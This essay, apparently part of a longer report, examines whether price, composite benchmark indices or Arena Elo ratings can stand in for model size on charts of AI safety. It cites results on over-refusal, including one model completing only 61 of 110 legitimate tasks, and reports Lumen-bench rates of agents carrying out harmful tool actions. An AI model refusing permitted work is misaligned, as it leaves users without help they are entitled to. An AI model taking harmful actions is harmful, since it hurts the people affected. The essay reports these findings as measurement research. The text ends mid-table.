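Anthropic raised the planned price of Claude 3.5 Haiku because the model performed well. In October 2024 the company announced that the model would come "for the same cost" as Claude 3 Haiku, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. When it went on sale in November, it cost $1 for input and $5 for output, four times the price of its predecessor, according to Willison. Anthropic had found in final testing that the model beat the company's former flagship on many benchmarks, and had raised the price "to reflect its increase in intelligence", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s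 new Claude 3.5 Haiku AI model is 4 times more expensive* (2024). The model was presumably the same size in November as in October, but its planned and actual prices are 0.6 apart on a log₁₀ axis.

A month later Anthropic cut the price by 20%. Willison (2024) noted that in the same announcement Anthropic offered a faster version on Amazon's servers at the old price, so one model was on sale at two prices, with speed the only difference between the versions.

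The Haiku case matters most for safety charts. If developers charge more for models that do better on benchmarks, price partly reflects capability regardless of size, and anything that correlates with capability will appear to correlate with price.

More recent price changes are harder to interpret because the models changed too. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 for input and $75 for output in June 2025. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25, a third of those prices. Anthropic may have made the model smaller, found cheaper ways to run it or accepted a lower margin. By November 2026, Opus was no longer Anthropic's most expensive line. *Science Prediction Universe* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 2.5 times the prices of Claude Opus 5.5.

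Price cuts as large as o3's are unusual. Zhu found that the list prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. An older model's price may therefore reflect market conditions at its launch more than what it costs to run today.

### Prices from different years

The cost of a given level of performance falls much faster than the price of any single model, because new models do the same work for less. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They estimated that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

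One of Roodman and Bye's examples is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 reached that score for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability before competitors catch up.

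A factor of 13 is 1.1 units on a log₁₀ axis, so two models that reach the same score a year apart can be further apart on a cost axis than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, whose prices differ by a factor of five. Putting both years on one axis can even reverse a trend. Suppose a tenfold higher price goes with 10 more points of safety within each year, but prices fall tenfold and safety rises by 20 points between the two years. Higher prices can then go with lower safety when both years are plotted together.

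| Model | Year | Price | log₁₀(price) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2024 | $1.00 | 0 | 50 |
| Large | 2024 | $10.00 | 1 | 60 |
| Small | 2026 | $0.10 | −1 | 70 |
| Large | 2026 | $1.00 | 0 | 80 |

The expensive model is the safer one in both years. But a least-squares line through all four data points falls by 5 points for every tenfold increase in price, which would suggest that expensive models are less safe.

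Old prices could be corrected for the general fall in prices, as economists correct for inflation, but estimates of that fall vary enormously. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the token price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. Zhu's estimate is much lower, at about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. Of the two 2026 estimates, Roodman and Bye's follows the cheapest way to reach a given score and counts the tokens used, while Zhu's averages list prices per token across the market. Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, but the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result.

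Correcting prices by dividing them by the going rate for a fixed benchmark score would also mix capability into a number meant to stand for size. It is simpler to compare prices only among models on sale in the same few months, or to rank models by price within each release period.

### Models whose size is public

Open-weight models allow a direct check on price as a measure of size, because many companies sell access to them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this market in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service that forwards requests to many hosting companies.

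The paper plots list prices against total and active parameters for a selection of large models. Price did not rise steadily with total parameters, and models with similar numbers of active parameters had different prices. The paper attributes the differences to architecture, operating costs, capacity planning, market positioning, volume discounts and the developer's official price.

Hosts seem to base their prices on the official price. For popular models, most charged within 5% of it, although their speeds varied widely. Prices would probably vary more if they followed each host's own costs. Still, sending about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests to selected hosts cost 37.8% less than the official price, for nominally the same model.

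The study gives no correlation between size and price, and its market data come from a single service. Several authors work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that choosing between hosts is worthwhile. They disclose this conflict of interest, which affects the savings figure more than the finding about size.

Sixteen open-weight models on the Lumen-bench price list have their total parameter count in their names. Across these, the rank correlation between size and blended price is about 0.57, so price is informative about size but very noisy. Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B all have about 8 billion parameters but cost $0.04, $0.10 and $0.57 respectively. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters but costs $0.27, less than half as much as Qwen3-8B.

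### Lumen-bench

Lumen-bench, which Bonás and colleagues released in October 2026, is the most detailed study to set safety results against price. It tests how 30 models respond to clearly wrong requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process, when they have access to 21 ordinary office tools for tasks like filtering job candidates or deleting files. The researchers ran each of 108 scenarios in five languages, with six variants of social pressure and two sets of standing instructions, only one of which told the model to refuse unethical requests. This gave 6,480 trials per model and 194,400 in all.

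The main measure is the harmful-action rate, the share of trials in which a model used a tool to carry out the harm (lower is safer). Another model, o4-mini, judged each case. On 83 Portuguese cases, it agreed with a human 89% of the time about whether the action was harmful.

The researchers sorted the models into four tiers by blended price.

| Tier | Blended price | Models | Median harmful-action rate | Mean | Range |
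|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | up to $0.28 | 9 | 2.53% | 8.13% | 0.39–27.55% |
| Low | $0.32–0.98 | 7 | 6.03% | 12.90% | 0.08–42.28% |
| Mid | $1.14–2.28 | 8 | 4.34% | 9.95% | 0.05–45.99% |
| Premium | above $2.28 | 6 | 0.17% | 0.51% | 0.00–1.50% |

The premium tier is clearly the safest, but the rate doesn't fall steadily as price rises. The budget tier has a lower median than either of the two tiers above it. Within each of the three cheaper tiers, the rates range from under half a percent to more than 27%, so a model's tier is a poor guide to how it will behave.

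Some models at both ends of the price range are exceptions. The budget model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, at $0.24, took harmful actions in 0.56% of trials, while Sabiá-4, a $3.25 premium model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, did so in 1.22%. Gemma-4-31B (0.23% at $0.32) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.28% at $0.39) were also safer than Sabiá-4 at about a tenth of its price.

The rank correlation between price and harmful-action rate across all 30 models is −0.378, and Bonás and colleagues call price a "weak marginal predictor". The published figures show that even this weak trend comes mostly from the six premium models. Without them, the correlation among the other 24 is only about −0.08. The blending weights matter much less. With w = 0.75 instead of 0.25, the correlation for the whole panel is about −0.35. The trend is therefore a difference between the six premium models and the rest, and a straight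 line across the whole price range would misrepresent it.

We also can't learn much about size from it. Among the 16 open-weight models with a parameter count in their names, the harmful-action rate has a rank correlation of about −0.35 with size and −0.11 with price. Sixteen models are too few for either figure to differ reliably from zero. But we would expect the correlation with price to be weaker if price follows size only loosely, because variation in price that is unrelated to size flattens the trend.

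This supports the researchers' warning against treating price as a measure of training compute or alignment work. They add that their blending weights only define a common index for comparison and do not estimate how much compute a model uses.

A low rate of harmful actions can also mean that a model doesn't act much. Bonás and colleagues gave each model 110 legitimate tasks with the same tools. Two premium models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, took no harmful actions in the whole study, but Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 61.

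### One developer's price list on one day

Price is most defensible as a rough ordering of models by size when one developer sells them at the same time. Comparing such models removes the effect of falling prices over the years and some of the differences in margins and hardware between companies. Lumen-bench contains three pairs of proprietary models from the same generation, and in each pair the more expensive model is safer.

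| Developer | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 mini: $1.30, 6.36% harmful | GPT-4.1: $6.50, 1.50% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: $1.19, 2.31% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $9.50, 0.00% |
| Maritaca AI | Sabiazinho-4: $0.65, 6.03% | Sabiá-4: $3.25, 1.22% |

This is more consistent than the trend across the whole market. It still can't separate size from safety training.

The rule also has to be limited to models of the same generation. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini costs less than a quarter as much as GPT-4.1, but it belongs to a later generation and took harmful actions in only 0.05% of trials. Among Alibaba's models, all four from the Qwen3 generation had rates above 15% and all four from Qwen3.5 had rates below 3%, although the two price ranges overlap almost entirely.

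Ranking models by price can put their sizes in the wrong order, even on a single day. On the morning of 10 June 2025, OpenAI charged four times as much for o3 as for GPT-4o, an older model that cost $2.50 for input and $10 for output. By the evening, o3 was cheaper than GPT-4o and cost the same as GPT-4.1. OpenAI's new o3-pro cost ten times the reduced price of o3. The company explained only that o3-pro "uses even more compute", which could mean longer reasoning without a larger model.

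Open-weight families have similar exceptions, though their prices may be set by third-party hosts. In Lumen-bench, Qwen3-32B costs less than both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Qwen3.5-27B costs more than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has more total parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token.

Price is therefore safest when used only to rank the sizes of models of the same generation and type, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A fivefold difference in price doesn't imply a fivefold difference in size. The names of such models usually give the order anyway, so price adds little information.

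## Composite benchmark scores as the axis

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. Unlike price, it doesn't depend on a company's profit margins, and outsiders can calculate it for any model they can query. But it is less suitable as a measure of size, because developers have many ways to raise benchmark scores without making a model larger.

### Principal component analysis

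Imagine a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The simplest index would be the average of each row, with every benchmark counting equally. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the weights from the data instead. It subtracts each benchmark's average, usually rescales the columns so that they vary by similar amounts, and then finds the weighted sum

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

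that varies most from model to model. Here x₁ to xₖ are a model's scores on the k benchmarks, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. This weighted sum is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

If a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, the first component captures most of the variation. In the simple case where every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, all the weights are equal and the first component's share of the variance is

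share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 15 benchmarks and r = 0.73, the share is about 75%. With r = 0 it would be only 7%.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 15. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. One sentence of the analysis reverses the last two figures, but its summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give them as reported here.

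A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too. But Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmark scores are higher when the models come from a wide span of dates, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024.

A small calculation gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Suppose two skills have nothing to do with each other, but developers improve both by 10 points a year. Around that trend, models vary independently on each skill with a standard deviation of 10 points. If release dates are spread evenly over T years, their variance is T²/12, and the correlation between the two skills is

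r = (10² × T²/12) / (10² × T²/12 + 10²)

The correlation between the skills is 0.08 among models from a single year and 0.68 among models spanning five years, which matches Epoch AI's median correlation between categories. Fifteen unrelated skills with a correlation of 0.68 would produce a first principal component that explains 70% of the variance, which would look like a strong general ability.

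### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

PCA needs a complete table, and few models have taken every benchmark. It also treats a gain from 50% to 60% like one from 89% to 99%, although the second may be much harder. The ECI deals with both problems by borrowing a statistical model from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Epoch AI gives the formula as

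score = σ(α × [C − D]), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the capability of the model, which becomes its ECI. D is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model with C = D should score 50%, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

Take two mathematics benchmarks, OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (much harder ones). The values D = 138 and α = 0.3 for the first, and D = 157 and α = 0.15 for the second, fit Epoch AI's published scores roughly, though they are not its own estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, has an ECI of 142.5 in the same data. Its expected scores are

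σ(0.3 × [142.5 − 138]) = σ(1.35) ≈ 79%

σ(0.15 × [142.5 − 157]) = σ(−2.18) ≈ 10%

and it actually scored 78% and 10%. The calculation also runs backwards. A score of 78% on the first benchmark implies C = 138 + ln(0.78/0.22)/0.3 ≈ 142.2, and 10% on the second implies about 142.4, so the two agree closely. Other models fit less well.

| Model | ECI | Competition problems: expected | Actual | FrontierMath: expected | Actual |
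|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 8% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 37% | 38% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 142.5 | 79% | 78% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 150.0 | 97% | 87% | 26% | 25% |

The formula uses only the difference between C and D. The predicted scores stay the same if 50 is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is doubled and every α is halved. Epoch AI therefore has to choose the scale, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In its FAQ, Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves".

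Epoch AI estimates all the values jointly, so adding a benchmark can change an older model's score. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, had an ECI of 134.9 in an early version of the data and 140.6 in the version of 1 September 2026. This 5.7-point increase is more than a quarter of the distance between the two anchors. A study should take all its ECI values from one version and record that version's date.

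Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score, but the estimates can still be imprecise. The 90% interval for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, runs from 127.5 to 139.4. Like the noise in prices, these errors tend to flatten a fitted line.

### The index as a substitute for compute

The idea of plotting results against an index, as one would against compute, comes largely from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 existing open-weight base models from 21 families instead of training models of different sizes. When they ran PCA on eight benchmarks, the first component captured nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%.

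Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9):

index = θ × log(compute) + ν

The efficiency θ and the starting level ν differ between model families. Ruan and colleagues use this line to convert every model's capability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it, which they call Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs (floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps). Like the effective size in the Densing Law, this figure describes a model's performance rather than the compute its developer actually used.

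The same conversion is possible with parameters and the ECI. Epoch AI's September 2026 data put Llama 2-7B at 98.4 and Llama 2-70B at 113.6, so a tenfold increase in size added 15.2 points. Llama 3.1-8B has an ECI of 115.4. On the Llama 2 line, that score belongs to a model with

7 billion × 10^((115.4 − 98.4) / 15.2) ≈ 92 billion parameters

which is more than eleven times its real size.

Ruan and colleagues then tested whether the index could forecast results on other tasks. They fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the scores of the 30 trained with more. The index gave much better forecasts than training compute did for several tasks on which ability had seemed to appear suddenly. In a separate test, they used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent accurately, without knowing its size. They also published forecasts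 in advance and checked them against 20 later models.

This is good evidence that an index can stand in for scale when the outcome is another capability. The index predicted better than compute did because it already reflects how efficiently each developer trains its models, which also makes it a poor measure of compute itself. Ruan and colleagues forecast capabilities, so their results give no reason to expect the same success with refusals or honesty, which depend heavily on post-training.

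Differences in efficiency also change the slope when safety is plotted against the ECI. In the ECI data, a tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a score about 15 points higher in the Llama 2 family, but only about 8 points higher in Llama 3.1, measured from the 8-billion to the 405-billion model. Suppose a tenfold increase in size made models in both families 6 points safer. Safety would then rise by 0.4 points per ECI point in the first family and by 0.75 in the second, even though size has the same effect in both.

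### How much of the index is size

In the University of Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied this with a much larger sample of 4,395 open-weight models and 19 reasoning tasks. Kearns used both PCA and factor analysis, a related method from psychology that treats each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error.

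Both methods produced one dominant dimension. The main factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors shared, and the first principal component accounted for at least 73% of the total variance. Neither method used model size as an input, yet a curve based on the logarithm of parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in the factor (R² = 0.474) and 53% of the variation in the component. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is best understood as a proxy for scale.

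The thesis's own numbers support a weaker conclusion, because about half of the variation in the dominant dimension is unrelated to parameter count. When Kearns removed the part of each task score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. If size were the main reason the same models do well on everything, the correlation should have fallen much further. Compute might account for more than parameter count does, because it also reflects the amount of training text.

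Kearns also tried to predict the best models' scores on a task from those of weaker models. The average squared error was 3.56 with parameter count alone, 1.47 with principal components of the other task scores, and 1.16 with Kearns's method, which combines size with hidden abilities. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Benchmark scores evidently contain a good deal of information that is missing from parameter count.

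The relationship between score and size is probably even weaker among the leading proprietary models. Kearns's sample spans a wide range of sizes, which makes the effect of size easier to detect. Kearns also measures that effect within one kind of test. Recent gains have come partly from methods that don't change the parameter count.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, some newer models outscore older ones of equal or larger size. Llama 2-70B (July 2023) has an ECI of 113.6 and Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) has 127.4. That gain of 13.8 points in 17 months is almost as much as a tenfold increase in size had added within Llama 2. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (April 2026) scores 145.0, compared with 129.0 for Llama 3.1-405B, with less than a tenth of the parameters. A smaller model can score higher even when the same developer releases both on the same day. Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small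 together in July 2026, and Inkling-Small has the slightly higher score, although the intervals overlap.

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models. Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout (0.7 on a log₁₀ scale), so a tenfold increase in compute came with about 9 ECI points for the non-reasoning models and 20 for the reasoning models. A 10-point gap between two models can therefore imply very different compute ratios, depending on when they came out.

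### The second component

The first component leaves some variation in scores unexplained, and part of that variation is related to which company developed the model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the scores behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight results. The first component captures about half the variance, less than in the other two studies, and its largest weights by magnitude are all positive.

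Models that score high on the second component do well on tasks that involve operating a computer or working as an agent, and badly on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The component is only borderline statistically significant, but Epoch AI thinks it reflects something real because it fits Anthropic's known focus on agents that write code.

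Two models with the same index can therefore have different strengths, depending partly on who made them. This matters in a safety test where models act as agents, because matching models on ECI doesn't hold their agentic ability fixed. If a Claude model and an OpenAI model have equal ECIs but the Claude model is the better agent, it has more opportunity to complete a harmful task and is also better at noticing that something is wrong.

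Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security. The cyber index would be a better horizontal axis than the general one for a test of whether models help with hacking.

The second component also affects how to interpret the first. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it raises all scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

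In a contingent world, a high index largely reflects how much work a developer has put into many separate skills. *Code Red!* suggests that richer developers also invest more in alignment, and this suggestion would then apply to the index as well as to size.

### The same weights at different scores

Reasoning effort affects a model's index as well as its cost per task. Epoch AI's earlier data listed some of the settings separately.

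| Model | Less reasoning | ECI | More reasoning | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 138.1 | up to 32,000 tokens | 142.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 136.2 | up to 64,000 tokens | 139.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | medium | 142.0 | high | 144.1 |
| GPT-5 | medium | 150.0 | high | 149.6 |

Reasoning adds 4.4 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's composite score and raises its score on the competition problems from 36% to 78%. At the rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, a model would have to be roughly two to four times as large to gain 4.4 points. For GPT-5, the higher setting makes no real difference.

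A safety study should use the same model settings for its safety tests and for the composite benchmark scores it plots them against. If it tests models with reasoning turned off but takes their benchmark scores from a table of best results, the two axes describe different configurations.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. The harness can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a lower total cost, with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

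GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 scored less than 8 points higher than GPT-6. Switching to the adapted harness raised GPT-6's score by 37 points and GPT-6.2's by 30, without changing either model's weights.

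OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings again keep the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. It isn't obvious which harness gives the right score, because the standard one treats all developers alike, while the adapted one is closer to how customers can use the model.

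An index dilutes such effects because it averages over many tests. If ARC-AGI-3 made up 5% of a weighted average, GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point difference would change the total by 1.5 points. That is small compared with the range of scores across the whole market, but it can reorder the leading models.

Developers can also train a model specifically for the benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this would make the ECI too high for some models, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. If so, an open-weight model is probably less capable than a proprietary one with the same ECI, and a comparison of their safety "at equal capability" would be slightly inaccurate.

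### The Artificial Analysis index and its hallucination test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses the weights for its Intelligence Index instead of estimating them from the data. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, 5.0.1.

| Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with many source files | 15% |
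| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across simulated business software | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode | Changes to real software projects | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| CritPt, hard subset | Scientific problems with checkable answers | 10% |
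| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: accuracy | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: 1 minus hallucination rate | 5% |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard questions of knowledge and reasoning | 10% |

The index includes a hallucination test. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including those in which the model declined to answer. The rate measures whether a model admits that it doesn't know something, which many people would count as honesty and therefore as part of safety.

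Suppose a model gets 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right, answers 900 wrongly and declines 600. Its hallucination rate is 900/1,500 = 60%. Its developer then trains it to decline 600 of the questions it used to get wrong. The rate falls to 300/1,500 = 20%, and the index rises by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. The model still gets 1,500 questions right and is no larger, but it has moved to the right on the capability axis. Its score on a safety test that measures honesty would probably rise as well.

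The hallucination rate counted for 6.25% of version 4 of the index. VentureBeat reported rates of 88% and 85% for two Google models and 48% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. At that weight, the difference between 88% and 48% was worth 2.5 index points. In July 2026, only 2 points separated the three leading models, according to the news digest *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

The effect on a safety chart depends on which models it covers. Suppose the non-hallucination rate varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and is unrelated to everything else in the index. With a weight of 5%, it contributes a standard deviation of 0.75 index points. If the rest of the index has a standard deviation of 10 points, as it might across the whole market, the correlation between the index and the non-hallucination rate is

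0.75 / √(10² + 0.75²) ≈ 0.07

which is negligible. Among a few leading models, the rest of the index might have a standard deviation of only 1 point. The correlation is then 0.75 / √(1² + 0.75²) = 0.6. A chart of honesty against "intelligence" for those models would slope upwards simply because honesty is on both axes.

The models with the highest index scores don't necessarily hallucinate least. Claude Opus 5 led the index in July with 61 points, but its hallucination rate was 50%, 14 percentage points higher than an earlier Opus model's. Its gains in other parts of the index evidently outweighed the higher hallucination rate.

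AutomationBench-AA also has a safety element. Each task has objectives the model must achieve and guardrails, which are conditions it must not break. A model that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task, however much of it the model completed. This is close to what a test of harmful actions by agents measures. A developer's safety filters can also lower the index, because the model may lose points for questions they block, although Artificial Analysis considers this effect immaterial.

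Where the component scores are public, the remedy is to remove the overlapping tests and recalculate the index from the rest. Ruan and colleagues' index also needs this correction because one of its eight inputs is TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Safety tests may also correlate with capability for other reasons, which this correction does not address.

Version changes are another source of error. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model architectures, keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields because the underlying tests differ. Even small revisions can change scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the AI system that grades some answers, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but one model gained 2.7 points.

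The single total also hides how a model's scores vary by subject. In Raschka's data, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26, based on scores of 41 for knowledge work, 19 for coding, 13 for science and 32 for general questions. Another model could have the same total with the opposite strengths.

### What one index point is worth

A fitted line on one of these charts has a slope in safety points per index point, and the size of an index point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI had put its two anchors 40 points apart instead of 20, every slope against the ECI would be half as steep. Epoch AI has changed its scale before. GPT-5 originally had a score of 2.7, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay about measuring AI progress. A slope of 0.5 per ECI point and a slope of 0.5 per point on the Artificial Analysis index aren't comparable. Correlations and R² don't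 have this problem, because stretching or shifting the axis doesn't change them.

The essay objects, more fundamentally, that even the relative sizes of gaps on the ECI come from its formula. Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that varies only in position and steepness. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. The essay accepts that the ECI usually puts models in the right order, but argues that the data cannot establish whether a step from 130 to 140 is as large as one from 140 to 150.

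Epoch AI considers the ECI linear, so equal increases should be equally impressive. It agrees that the slope of a trend has no meaning by itself, but it treats a change in slope as evidence of faster or slower progress. The essay also rejects this inference. The record ECI began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models were arriving, but many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time and may have biased the index towards what the new models do best. The essay calls its evidence for this "far from conclusive".

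The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of a safety trend. If three models have ECIs of 130, 140 and 150 and safety scores of 50, 60 and 70, safety rises in a straight line with ECI. The formula for the competition problems above converts those ECIs to expected scores of 8%, 65% and 97%. With these scores on the horizontal axis, safety rises by 0.18 points per percentage point between the first two models and by 0.31 between the last two. The trend in the same three models now appears to steepen as capability increases.

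Claims that safety improves faster or slower at high capability are therefore weak if they depend on the shape of such a curve. The order of the models is more reliable. In the essay, the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of models by ECI, so most conclusions about whether safety rises or falls should still hold on a different scale.

Comparing models with nearly equal scores avoids the problem of units. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150.00 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.97 (90% interval 148.0 to 152.7). If one of them does much better on a safety test, the reason is unlikely to be a difference in general capability, but it could still be a hidden difference in size.

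## Elo ratings from human votes as the axis

A capability index depends on someone's choice of benchmarks, but an Elo rating from a voting site does not, because members of the public supply the questions and judge the answers. The best-known site, Arena (formerly LMArena), began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Larger models can earn higher ratings by giving better answers, but a developer can also raise a model's rating by making it chattier or less likely to refuse.

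### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. A plain share of wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents, so the site gives every model a rating R such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 64% of the time. A lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points.

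The formula comes from chess, where the Elo system adjusts both players' ratings after each game. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site started with that system and later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates all the ratings together from all the votes. Bradley-Terry gives each model a positive strength π and sets P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j). Substituting R = 400 × log₁₀(π) gives the formula above, and people still call the result an Elo rating. As with the ECI, only the gaps between ratings are meaningful.

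The ratings are also uncertain. After n votes against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points, which is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 3.5 after 10,000.

### What voters reward

Voters can reward correctness only where they can check it. A programmer can run the code in both answers, but someone asking about an unfamiliar illness may have to judge mostly by how clear and confident each answer sounds. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong language models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. People's votes are therefore far from random, but the agreement could come from shared preferences about presentation as well as from accuracy.

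Answer length has a large effect on votes. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 contests from the site, each with a single prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer than average won 7.9 percentage points more often and lost 5.8 points less often, after adjusting for which models were competing. If a tie counts as half a win, the combined effect is worth almost 50 rating points. Some of the advantage may be deserved, since longer answers can contain more useful material.

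Developers can tune models for these preferences directly. In April 2025 LMArena said the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added that Meta should have made this clearer, and it arranged to test the downloadable version separately. A study that tested the safety of the downloadable model but used the customised model's rating would have plotted two different models as one.

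Style control is the site's own partial remedy. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site at the time, added four features of the answers to the calculation: length, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. In simplified form, with a single style feature,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i − γd)/400))

where d is how much more of the feature model i's answer has, and γ is the number of rating points that voters give for one unit of it. The computer estimates γ together with the ratings. Suppose a model wins 64% of its contests against an equally long-standing rival, and its answers are always one unit longer. If γ is 48, its lead falls from 100 points to 52 under style control, which would mean winning about 57% of contests between answers of equal length.

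Style control lowers the ratings of models that win because of length and formatting, and raises those of terse models. It can overcorrect if length correlates with real quality, and it doesn't adjust for tone or flattery. It also doesn't remove the penalty for refusing. Refusals are usually short, but Pasch found a large penalty even after adjusting for length.

### How refusals and flattery move the rating

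Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, then trained a classifier and applied it to the full set. The classifier was 88% accurate on unseen examples. It separates refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as having no access to live data. It also identifies disclaimers, where the model gives a warning but attempts the task.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
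| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
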